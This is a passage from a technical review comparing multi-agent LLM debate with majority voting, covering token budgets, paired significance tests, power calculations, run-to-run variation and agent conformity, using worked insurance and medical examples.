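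We can therefore measure the budget in at least three ways: in calls, generated tokens or total tokens. Matching calls favors debate. If Ferreira and colleagues had matched total tokens, the vote could have used about 30 answers instead of nine. The extra answers might have added little, since copies of a model share errors, but debate would have had to beat the larger vote. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so the difference in price between debate and voting lies between the difference in generated tokens and the difference in total tokens.

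Nguyen and colleagues tested a stricter rule, under which each agent has one window of tokens for both reading and reasoning. If the window holds $W$ tokens, the question takes $q$, fixed instructions take $c$ and each peer's message takes $m$, then an agent in a group of $n$ has

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens left for its own reasoning. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200, the instructions 100 and each message 300. An agent that only votes can reason for 1,700 tokens, while a debater with four peers has 500. A long case file makes this worse, because $q$ is large before anyone has said anything.

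Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings with equal context windows and group sizes. Debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap nearly vanished when the window was large. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate beat voting when each agent had its own context instead of a shared budget. Which method does better can therefore depend on which resource is limited. An insurer that pays by the token should compare methods at equal cost, and also at equal time if its underwriters are waiting for an answer.

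### Results in favour of debate

*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) found that debate was more accurate than voting at inferring an unstated property of a product, such as a shoe's heel height, from its photograph and title in an online shop. On 1,610 products, a single call to GPT-4o was 85.7% accurate. A vote among ten answers scored 86.7%, and a five-round debate between two agents, which also took ten calls, scored 87.9%. Huang and Caragea matched the number of calls rather than tokens, arguing that equal token budgets are hard to enforce and can mislead.

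The 87.9% is probably too high. Another table in the same paper gives 86.8% for two agents over five rounds, or 87.2% when the total is recalculated from its five product groups. The 87.9% exactly matches the result of combining the best round for each product group (round five for clothing, round three for home goods and round two for the rest). Someone running the system on new products wouldn't know which round to pick. With a fixed five rounds, the lead over voting shrinks from 1.2 points to between 0.1 and 0.5.

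A shorter debate did better. Two agents each answered once and revised once, for a total of four calls, and scored 87.4%, 0.7 points above the ten-vote result. This version averaged 87.5% over three runs. Choosing the best of the seven arrangements in that table slightly overstates its advantage, and Huang and Caragea report no repeated runs for the vote. Even so, a small gain from fewer calls is the most promising result for debate in these studies. Huang and Caragea tested six models, and all improved by 1.0 to 4.6 points with one exchange, but they compared only GPT-4o with voting.

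Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, also found that plain debate scored higher than a vote. They tested four agents, after three rounds of exchange, against a vote among 20 answers, and describe the budgets as matched. Averaged over eight question sets, debate scored 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B, both small open models.

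Much of Qwen's gain comes from a single subject, moral judgement, where debate scored 50% on 60 questions and the vote scored 30%. Without that subject, debate averages 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. In a later repeat with five runs and no vote, plain debate averaged 67.7% on moral judgement, so its score there depends heavily on details of the run.

The simple average also gives a 60-question subject as much weight as a set of 739 mathematics problems. If every question counts equally, debate got 33 more of the 1,685 questions right than the vote did with Qwen (2.0 points) and eight more with OLMo (0.5 points). Its most consistent advantage was on GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, where it led by 3.2 points with Qwen and 3.8 with OLMo. On competition mathematics, OLMo did better with the vote.

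Zhao and colleagues got further gains by choosing better debaters. They made many copies of each model with small random changes to its weights, then picked four that answered different questions correctly. When they used labelled training questions to choose the four, the averages rose to 77.0% for Qwen and 62.6% for OLMo. A vote among altered copies scored 75.5% and 60.7%, so part of the improvement over the original 20-answer vote comes from the altered copies.

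One of their controls checked whether the gain came from the full system's final rule, which takes a vote and asks a judge to break ties. Applying this rule directly to the first answers raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, while applying it after three rounds of debate gave 78.5%. The tie-breaking judge therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The 78.5% result also took several times as many calls, so this control doesn't replace the comparison with a matched vote.

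Zhao and colleagues also tested uninformative messages, but got a different result from Bertalanič and Fortuna. They used questions that at least one agent had first answered correctly and another incorrectly, and varied what one agent read before answering again. With neutral messages, the agent was right 32.5% of the time on average. Three messages supporting the correct answer raised this to 65.5%, while reasoning taken from other questions lowered it to 22.5%. These models do respond to relevant support, but the researchers had to know the right answer to choose that support, and in a real debate a wrong peer can also supply messages.

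Debate produced a large gain in one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's side experiments, where a team of five Llama and five Ministral copies scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debating and 50.0% after reconsidering alone. On MMLU-Hard, the same team did worse with debate, scoring 48.0% compared with 54.5% after reconsidering alone. Both comparisons come from a single run on 100 questions.

### Whether the results carry over to stronger models

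None of these six studies ran a matched comparison on a leading model from 2026. GPT-4o was the only closed commercial model they tested against a vote, and most of the other models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models make more errors, which makes an effect easier to measure, but their debates may go differently from those of leading models.

Tests on somewhat stronger models gave mixed results. Choi and colleagues repeated their comparison with Qwen2.5-32B and still attributed most of the gain to voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same model on GSM-Hard, where agents scored 58.6% after debating and 63.0% after reconsidering alone. They also tested ten Qwen3-8B agents in a mode that reasons at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard, these agents scored 86% with an immediate vote, 87% after reconsidering alone and 90% after debating. Debate therefore led by three or four questions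 out of 100, but on GSM-Hard it scored slightly below both alternatives.

Zhao and colleagues tested two small models and found that debate gained almost nothing over an immediate vote with Qwen2.5-3B, but stayed ahead in every round with the newer Qwen3-4B. The two models' averages covered different sets of questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. The shared discussions that Yang and colleagues ran with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, are also encouraging, although they relied on retries that a system in actual use wouldn't have.

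A stronger model might judge its peers' arguments better and so benefit more from them, but it also leaves less room for improvement. Suppose a single call is right on 97% of 500 cases and a vote fixes five of the 15 errors. A debate that fixed three more errors than the vote, and introduced no new ones, would raise accuracy by another 0.6 points. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three cases.

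## Testing whether two accuracies differ

McNemar's test is the standard test for comparing two systems scored on the same cases. It ignores the cases where both systems are right or both are wrong, and treats the rest as coin tosses. Suppose a debate gets three cases right that a vote gets wrong, and the vote gets none right that the debate gets wrong. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the debate is better.

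### Why the comparison goes case by case

Suppose a Proposer gets 460 of 500 cases right, and two different critic loops each raise that to 470.

| | Loop A right | Loop A wrong | Loop B right | Loop B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer right | 458 | 2 | 440 | 20 |
| Proposer wrong | 12 | 28 | 30 | 10 |

If a loop repairs $b$ decisions and breaks $c$ out of $n$ cases, its accuracy gain is $(b-c)/n$. Loop A repaired 12 decisions and broke 2, while Loop B repaired 30 and broke 20. Both gained two points, but Loop B's split is closer to even and so much easier to get by luck. Two accuracy figures alone, such as Roy and Singh's 92% and 96%, therefore don't determine how strong the evidence for a difference is.

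Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends testing the differences on individual questions for this reason. If we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of cases, the standard error of the gain (its typical error due to chance) would be 1.6 points for either loop. With the cases paired, it is 0.7 points for Loop A and 1.4 for Loop B. Pairing helps because systems tend to find the same cases hard, so an unusually hard set of cases lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared models in 40 pairings and found that an unpaired test would typically need 2.15 times as many cases. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.)

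Pairing requires no extra work beyond recording which answer belongs to which case. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had outcomes for 5,000 problems but had not linked them across conditions, so one of its main comparisons rested on three run averages and could not use McNemar's test.

### McNemar's test as coin tosses

If two systems are equally accurate, a discordant case is as likely to favour one as the other. The number of repairs among the $b+c$ discordant cases then behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction:

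$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If the two counts are equal, the formula gives more than 1, and we take $p$ to be 1.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method repairs eight of 20 cases and breaks one. Treating the nine changed cases as fair coin tosses gives $2^9 = 512$ equally likely sequences. Nine of these sequences contain exactly eight heads and one contains nine, so the chance of at least eight heads is 10/512. Doubling this to include eight or more tails gives 20/512, or about 0.039. The other 11 cases don't enter the calculation.

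The same formula gives $p = 0.013$ for Loop A and $p = 0.20$ for Loop B. A comparison with five or fewer discordant cases can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however many cases the systems agree on, because even five repairs and no breaks give $p = 0.063$.

The exact test is slightly too cautious, because with few tosses the possible p-values are far apart. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the 20-case example, this lowers the p-value from 0.039 to 0.021. Arawjo also recommends mid-p for tests with fewer than 100 cases. The choice of test rarely matters, but researchers should make it before seeing the results. Kotawala found one case where two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and a common approximation gave $p = 0.049$ while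 the exact test gave 0.054.

### An interval for the gain

A p-value doesn't tell an insurer whether the gain is likely to be half a point or four points. For that we need a confidence interval. Give each case a score of +1 if the system repaired it, −1 if it broke it and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, and the usual formula for the standard error of an average gives this 95% interval:

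$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

For Loop A, the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. For Loop B, it runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a large gain.

The formula is unreliable when there are few discordant cases. With four repairs, no breaks and 500 cases, it gives an interval that starts just above zero, although the exact test gives $p = 0.125$. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for small tests, adds one imaginary repair and one imaginary break before applying the formula. In this example, it runs from −0.2 to 1.8 points.

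Another common method is the bootstrap, which redraws the cases at random many times and records how much the gain varies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the bootstrap and the coin-toss test give nearly the same answer when there are plenty of cases. But in Arawjo's simulations with up to 100 cases, bootstrap intervals for paired right-or-wrong scores were too narrow.

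### A medical triage example

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) tested how well models could choose a medical specialty from a patient's own description of a problem. It used 546 descriptions, labeled by a majority vote of three physicians. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 90.3% right and Grok 4.5 got 88.3%.

Comparing the models case by case gives evidence that Gemini is more accurate than Grok, even though their separate 95% intervals overlap widely (87.5% to 92.5% for Gemini and 85.3% to 90.7% for Grok). The models differed in correctness in only 23 cases, and Gemini was right in 17 of those. The exact test gives $p = 0.035$, and the formula above gives an interval of 0.3 to 3.7 points for the difference. A bootstrap by Ali and colleagues gave 0.4 to 3.9.

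This was one of four comparisons on the same cases, and each comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. With four independent tests of equally good systems, the probability that at least one gives $p < 0.05$ is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Ali and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.
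3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap every value at 1.

The other comparisons involved XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on this task, and two older kinds of text classifier, SVM and Bi-LSTM.

| Comparison | Right only in first / only in second | Raw p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 / 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.004 |
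| Gemini and Grok | 17 / 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.104 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 / 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.444 |
| SVM and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 / 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.470 |

The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by four. Holm's correction can use smaller multipliers after the first because, if the SVM's lead over Bi-LSTM is real, only three comparisons remain that could produce a false finding. Both corrections keep the risk of any false finding at 5% or less. Gemini's lead over Grok isn't statistically significant after either correction.

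The corrected value may still be too favourable to Gemini. Gemini scored highest and Grok lowest of the study's five general-purpose models, so comparing them picks the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of models.

Correction also makes real differences harder to find. By Kotawala's calculation, a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of cases each comparison needs. When comparisons share systems and cases, their results tend to be correlated, and the Romano–Wolf method uses this correlation to correct less severely. Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 cases. The easiest solution is to name one main comparison before the test, such as the critic loop against a vote with the same budget. That comparison needs no correction if the researchers present all the others as exploratory.

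### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real gain of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Let $\delta$ be the gain they want to detect and $d$ the discordant share, $(b+c)/n$. The number of cases needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the systems were equally accurate, the standard error of the gain would be $\sqrt{d/n}$, and a result needs to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true gain is $\delta$, the standard error is $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$, and $\delta$ has to be 0.84 of these standard errors above the significance threshold for 80% of results to pass it. Solving $\delta = 1.96\sqrt{d/n} + 0.84\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$ for $n$ gives the formula, which is close to $7.8\,d/\delta^2$ for small gains.

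| Gain to detect | 5% discordant | 8% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 240 | 390 | 980 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,600 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 6,300 | 15,700 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. That number also rises with the share of discordant cases. This gives critic loops an advantage in testing, because a loop that leaves most decisions unchanged has few discordant cases, while a debate that starts from fresh answers may have many. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about two ways of improving a video question-answering system. With the same number of cases, a 3.0-point gain from one was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from the other because the first changed fewer answers.

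A pilot test can supply both quantities. The repair-and-break formula gives the gain as $(1-a)r - ah$, where $a$ is the Proposer's accuracy, $r$ the repair rate and $h$ the break rate. The discordant share is $(1-a)r + ah$. Suppose the Proposer is 92% accurate, and the loop repairs half of its errors and breaks 1% of its right decisions. The expected gain is then 3.1 points with 4.9% of cases discordant, so the test needs about 400 cases.

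Without a pilot, the two accuracies still limit how large the discordant share can be. For a rise from 92% to 96%, it must lie between 4%, if the loop turns no correct answer into a wrong one, and 12%, if the two systems never miss the same case. The test therefore needs between 190 and 590 cases. The upper limit is the safe choice, and a clinical study, *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, used it to plan its comparison of two screening tools.

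Three of the five calculators and formulas that Kotawala checked are designed for separate groups and return the number of cases per group. A user who multiplies that number by one minus the correlation between the systems, to account for pairing, will get about half the number of cases needed. In Kotawala's example, the user would plan for 515 cases but need 1,028.

When the number of cases is fixed, we can solve the formula for the smallest gain the test would detect 80% of the time, which is about $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$. With 500 cases and 8% discordant, that is 3.5 points. With 100 cases and 10% discordant, it is about nine points. Several debate comparisons so far used 100 questions per task, so a lead of three or four questions is weak evidence for or against a real difference.

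Smaller gains can still be significant in a small test, but the test then overestimates them. With 500 cases, 8% of them discordant, the measured gain must reach about 2.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is one point, every significant positive result will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

A significant result may also fail to repeat. If a result has a p-value of 0.05 and the true gain equals the measured one, a second test of the same size has only about a 50% chance of being significant. Kotawala therefore asks whether a test had enough cases to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. Of the 40 model pairings, 11 failed this standard, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. Every pairing with a gap above five points passed.

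### Variation between runs

Models can answer the same case differently each time, so part of a measured gain can come from one lucky run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation by running six configurations of software-fixing agents ten times each on 500 tasks, according to the summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). The standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

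These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the test. Miller and Wang both distinguish random variation in the answers an agent generates from random variation in which tasks are chosen, and extra runs reduce only the first. With 36 runs, we might be confident that one agent is better on those 500 tasks and still not know whether it would be better on another 500. An insurer cares about future applications, so its interval has to allow for both kinds of variation.

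Extra runs can still help a lot. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) of the model's score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang found that for most pairs of models, randomness in the answers contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions did. The table shows his estimates for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

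| Method | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

To combine runs, average each system's scores on each case, then subtract one average from the other to get a difference $D_i$ for case $i$. The overall gain is the mean of these differences, $\bar{D}$, and its standard error is

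$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (D_i-\bar{D})^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Five runs on the same 500 cases still give a sample size of 500. Entering the results into McNemar's test as 2,500 cases would make the p-value far too small, because five answers to one question aren't independent evidence of accuracy on other questions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run in which one configuration beat another by 0.054 overall on a family of five tasks, and by 0.300 on one of them. If the overall score is a plain average, that task contributed 0.060, more than the whole lead. The author then ran every task three times and averaged the repeats, which left five paired observations. This is the right calculation, but five observations are very few, and more repeats of the same tasks would not add to them.

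Another way to reduce noise is to start both systems from the same answers. If a critic loop begins with the Proposer's stored draft, every discordant case comes from the critique and revision. If the Proposer runs again for the comparison, some cases will differ because it answered twice. Running the Proposer twice and comparing the runs shows how many discordant cases appear without any critic. Similarly, when debate is compared with a vote, the vote can include the debaters' first answers.

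When a model grades the answers, its grading adds variation to the scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), scores from repeated agent runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. In a separate check, judging identical work three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively. Fresh agent runs don't show how much of the variation comes from the judge, so grading some fixed answers more than once is worthwhile.

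Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to remove this variation, unless the system will run at the lower setting. Miller points out that it can change the accuracy and make the chance of a correct answer vary more between cases. At temperature zero, a model might always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. This wider spread between cases can increase the part of the uncertainty that extra runs can't reduce.

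Averaging over many runs can also detect differences that don't matter in use. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that the second is better, but if each model took a majority vote among many independent answers, both would score close to 100%. If a system will use voting, each test run should therefore include the full vote.

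### Cases that come in groups

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the discordant cases are independent. This assumption fails when several questions concern the same patient, because a Critic that spots one overlooked diagnosis may correct five answers at once. It also fails when several insurance applications come from one broker who always fills in the form the same way.

Suppose a loop repairs eight cases and breaks one, which gives $p = 0.039$, but five of the repairs concern one patient. If the other four cases come from four different patients, the loop did better on four patients and worse on one. A sign test that counts each patient once gives $p = 0.375$.

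Counting patients discards information about how much each one's results changed. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which keep that information. For each group, add up the differences between its cases and the overall gain. Square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of cases:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\left(\sum_{i \in g}(D_i-\bar{D})\right)^2}$$

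If the cases in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. If the cases are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error of one model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test with the same 250 problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on a third test with about three questions per passage.

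Kotawala uses the design effect, which is roughly the factor by which grouping raises the number of cases needed:

$$1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}$$

Here $m$ is the average group size, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the differences are within a group. For 500 questions about 100 patients with an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the questions give about as much information as 280 independent cases.

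Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same group can greatly increase the number of questions needed when groups are large. Kotawala divided MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, into its 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models on its leaderboard were 6.6 points apart, and detecting that gap would take only 432 independent questions. The ICC was just 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it raised the number required to 13,621. Much of the gap came from particular subjects, so another mix of subjects might have produced a different result. The test had too few questions to detect the gap for four of nine pairs of neighbouring models before this correction, and for six after it. Fourteen groups are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the test was too small for at least five pairs in 99.9% of Kotawala's resamples.

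### The best of many prompts

The best of several versions tends to score too high by luck, as in the earlier example of 20 Critic prompts. How much too high depends on the standard error of each measured gain, which is about 1.3 points with 500 cases, 8% of them discordant. If ten versions have no effect on accuracy and their errors are independent, the best will still appear about two points better on average, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The chance that at least one of the ten shows a significant gain is about 22%.

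*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this effect on systems that generate several rewrites and keep the highest-scoring one. The researchers rescored the chosen rewrites on 600 separate cases. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 cases used for selection, the measured gains exceeded the true ones by about as much as the random-noise calculation predicted. Many such systems also reuse the same selection cases in every round, which gives them repeated chances to pick a version that scored well by chance.

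A Holm correction across all ten versions would limit false positives, but the winning version's measured gain would still be too high. Testing only that version, on cases not used for prompt tuning, avoids both problems.

### Showing that two methods are practically equal

Suppose a debate and a cheaper vote differ in accuracy by less than a point, with a p-value of 0.6. The p-value doesn't justify the insurer treating them as equally good and using the vote, because a test with too few cases can miss even a large difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that shrinking a model leaves its accuracy almost unchanged.

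To support such a claim, the insurer first has to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the debate is neither better nor worse by more than the margin, with a 5% error rate for each check. As *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains, the methods count as equivalent if the entire 90% interval for their paired difference lies within the margin. The interval uses the same formula as before, with 1.645 in place of 1.96.

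Suppose only the debate is right in 22 of 500 cases, and only the vote is right in 18. The debate leads by 0.8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 2.9. The methods are equivalent within a margin of three points, but the test can't show that they are equivalent within two.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of model designs and found five equivalent with a strict margin and all ten with a slightly wider one. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points and found that 12 models performed equivalently in both languages, although McNemar's test had found differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. Both results can be right, because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. But with a ten-point margin, nearly every critic or debate in the research so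 far would count as equivalent to its baseline.

A margin chosen after seeing the data can't support a claim of equivalence the way one chosen beforehand can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its comparisons would have passed, and treats it only as a bound on the size of the effect. For the difference between the debate and the vote, that bound would be about 2.9 points.

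If the vote is cheaper, the insurer only needs to show that it isn't less accurate than the debate by more than the margin, which is called non-inferiority. It doesn't need to rule out that the vote is more accurate. The example doesn't show non-inferiority with a two-point margin, because the debate could be up to 2.9 points more accurate, so the insurer would need a larger test. If the two methods are equally accurate and disagree in 8% of cases, a full equivalence test with a two-point margin needs about 1,700 cases for 80% power, and a non-inferiority test needs about 1,200.

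## Finding out why an exchange helped or hurt

Suppose a test finds that a debate is exactly as accurate as agents that reconsider alone. The agents may have ignored one another, in which case better arguments might help. Or they may have changed answers from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong. In that case the arguments already persuade agents, but those for wrong answers persuade them as well as those for right answers. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a log of each agent's answers.

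### Counting the changes

A useful test records every agent's first answer to each case, then runs two branches from it. In one, the agent reads its peers' messages and answers again; the other is the no-peer control. With expert labels, each change can be classified as wrong to right, right to wrong, or one wrong answer to another. The test also logs the group's final answer in each branch, because an insurer would act on that answer.

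Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, did this with five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents' first answers differed on 1,048 questions. Eight of those lacked later data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 individual answers to follow. A third branch showed agents their peers' answers without the reasoning.

| | First answers | Reconsider alone | See peers' answers | See answers and reasoning |
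|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers that changed | – | 37.0% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Individual accuracy, 1,040 disputed questions | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, all 4,900 questions | 76.22% | 77.35% | 77.18% | 77.35% |
| Tokens per question | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed in the control, where agents had no peer input. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw only their peers' answers, 55% also changed in the control, though not always to the same answer.

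The majority vote was right on 77.35% of questions both after agents reconsidered alone and after full debate. On 107 questions it was wrong after reconsidering alone but right after debate, and on another 107 the reverse was true. Some of these 214 changes would probably have appeared between two runs of the same method. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is −0.59 to +0.59 points, narrow enough to count as equivalence within a one-point margin. Full debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

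Even the wording of the request affects how often a model changes its answer. On 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

The rise in individual accuracy from 36.9% to 42.2% may overstate the value of reconsidering, because Hao and colleagues followed only questions on which the agents disagreed. For example, if each agent has a 90% chance of getting a question right, all five are right 59% of the time, and the question is then excluded. When they disagree, only about 76% of their answers are right on average, and drawing new answers would bring that back to 90%. This effect applies to every branch, so it doesn't favour either reconsidering alone or debating.

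### Who had a right answer to copy

The next table sorts the changed answers by what prompted the change. Agents in the second row kept their answer when they reconsidered alone but adopted a peer's answer when they saw it. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Agents in the third row adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peer's reasoning.

| What changed the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
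|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone (1,923) | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers (960) | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning (487) | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone produced a net gain of 275 right answers. Conformity added 54, and the agents that gave way only to reasoning lost 20.

The gains were small partly because many agents had no correct answer to copy. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that remained after the control, 49% came from agents with no correct peers, and only 11% came from agents whose peers were mostly correct. In a separate test, the researchers gave each of 250 agents with wrong answers four made-up peers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

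Agents gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's answer, 33% of wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer when they saw it, while 24% of right agents switched to a wrong one. With reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%.

But an agent that was the only one with the right answer usually gave way. It switched to a wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing its peers' answers and 96% of the time after reading their reasoning, though these figures come from only 98 cases. It also persuaded few others. When an agent shared a wrong answer with three peers, it switched to the remaining peer's right answer 19% of the time, and 15% of the time when it could read that peer's reasoning. In the restaurant debate, only Agent 4 has noticed the bar at the start, so it would be at high risk of giving way.

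The prompt may have made this worse, because it gave each agent four peers' reasoning and the agent's own previous answer, but not the reasoning behind that answer. Someone building a debate could add that reasoning to the prompt and test whether lone agents keep their answers more often.

These patterns also explain how agents can improve while the vote doesn't. If four of five agents are right and the fifth joins them, individual accuracy rises but the vote was already right. If three are right and one of them switches to the other two agents' wrong answer, the majority becomes wrong.

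### Conformity and persuasive nonsense

To see what persuades a model, Hao and colleagues gave it a right answer, presented as its own, and a wrong answer from one peer. They chose 500 cases because agents had seemed easy to mislead on those questions. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
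| A wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and vague text that fitted any question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a false argument about this question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The vague text contained statements like "this answer fits the overall context". It made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less likely. In a second version of the experiment, it had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the result depends on details of the materials. A false argument about the actual question persuaded all three models more than the vague text did.

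The levels for GPT-4o are too high to describe ordinary debates. The 500 cases were selected because GPT-4o was easily misled on them, and in 193 of them the "peer's" wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given. In a test with less selectively chosen cases, GPT-4o abandoned its own right answer only 5% of the time when three peers gave a wrong answer and one gave the right answer. Most of those questions were probably easier than the ones on which agents naturally disagree.

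Copies of a newer model may rarely disagree, which leaves little to debate. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions. On those, conformity corrected 40 individual answers and made 39 wrong. Copies of Qwen3-Plus disagreed on 337 questions, where conformity corrected 39 answers and made 37 wrong. Qwen also changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, so control results from one model can't be used for another.

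To keep agents from following the crowd, Hao and colleagues told them to change an answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong. When the researchers used the answer key to pick out right answers at high risk of changing, the instruction raised accuracy in that group by 14.6 points. Because nobody has the key in actual use, they also trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the first answers, which agents would adopt a peer's answer, and gave the instruction to the 20% most likely to do so. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy showed no detectable change.

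The predictor was much better at forecasting whether an agent would switch than whether switching would do harm. Given one agent that switched and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time. A version that looked only for harmful switches was correct 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' stated confidence helped little, since it averaged 99% when they were right and 97% when they were wrong.

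### What voting gains and how shared errors remove it

Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no decision right, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} = 0.683$$

so a vote adds eight points. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time and adds nothing. If they give identical answers on half the cases and independent ones on the rest, the vote is right about 64% of the time. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, and by the formula that Nguyen, Gupta and Le use, five agents are worth only 1.7 independent ones.

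When agents find the same cases hard, their vote can be less accurate than a single agent. Suppose each agent is right on 90% of the easy half of cases and 30% of the hard half, an average of 60%. The vote is right on 99% of the easy cases but only 16% of the hard ones, or about 58% overall.

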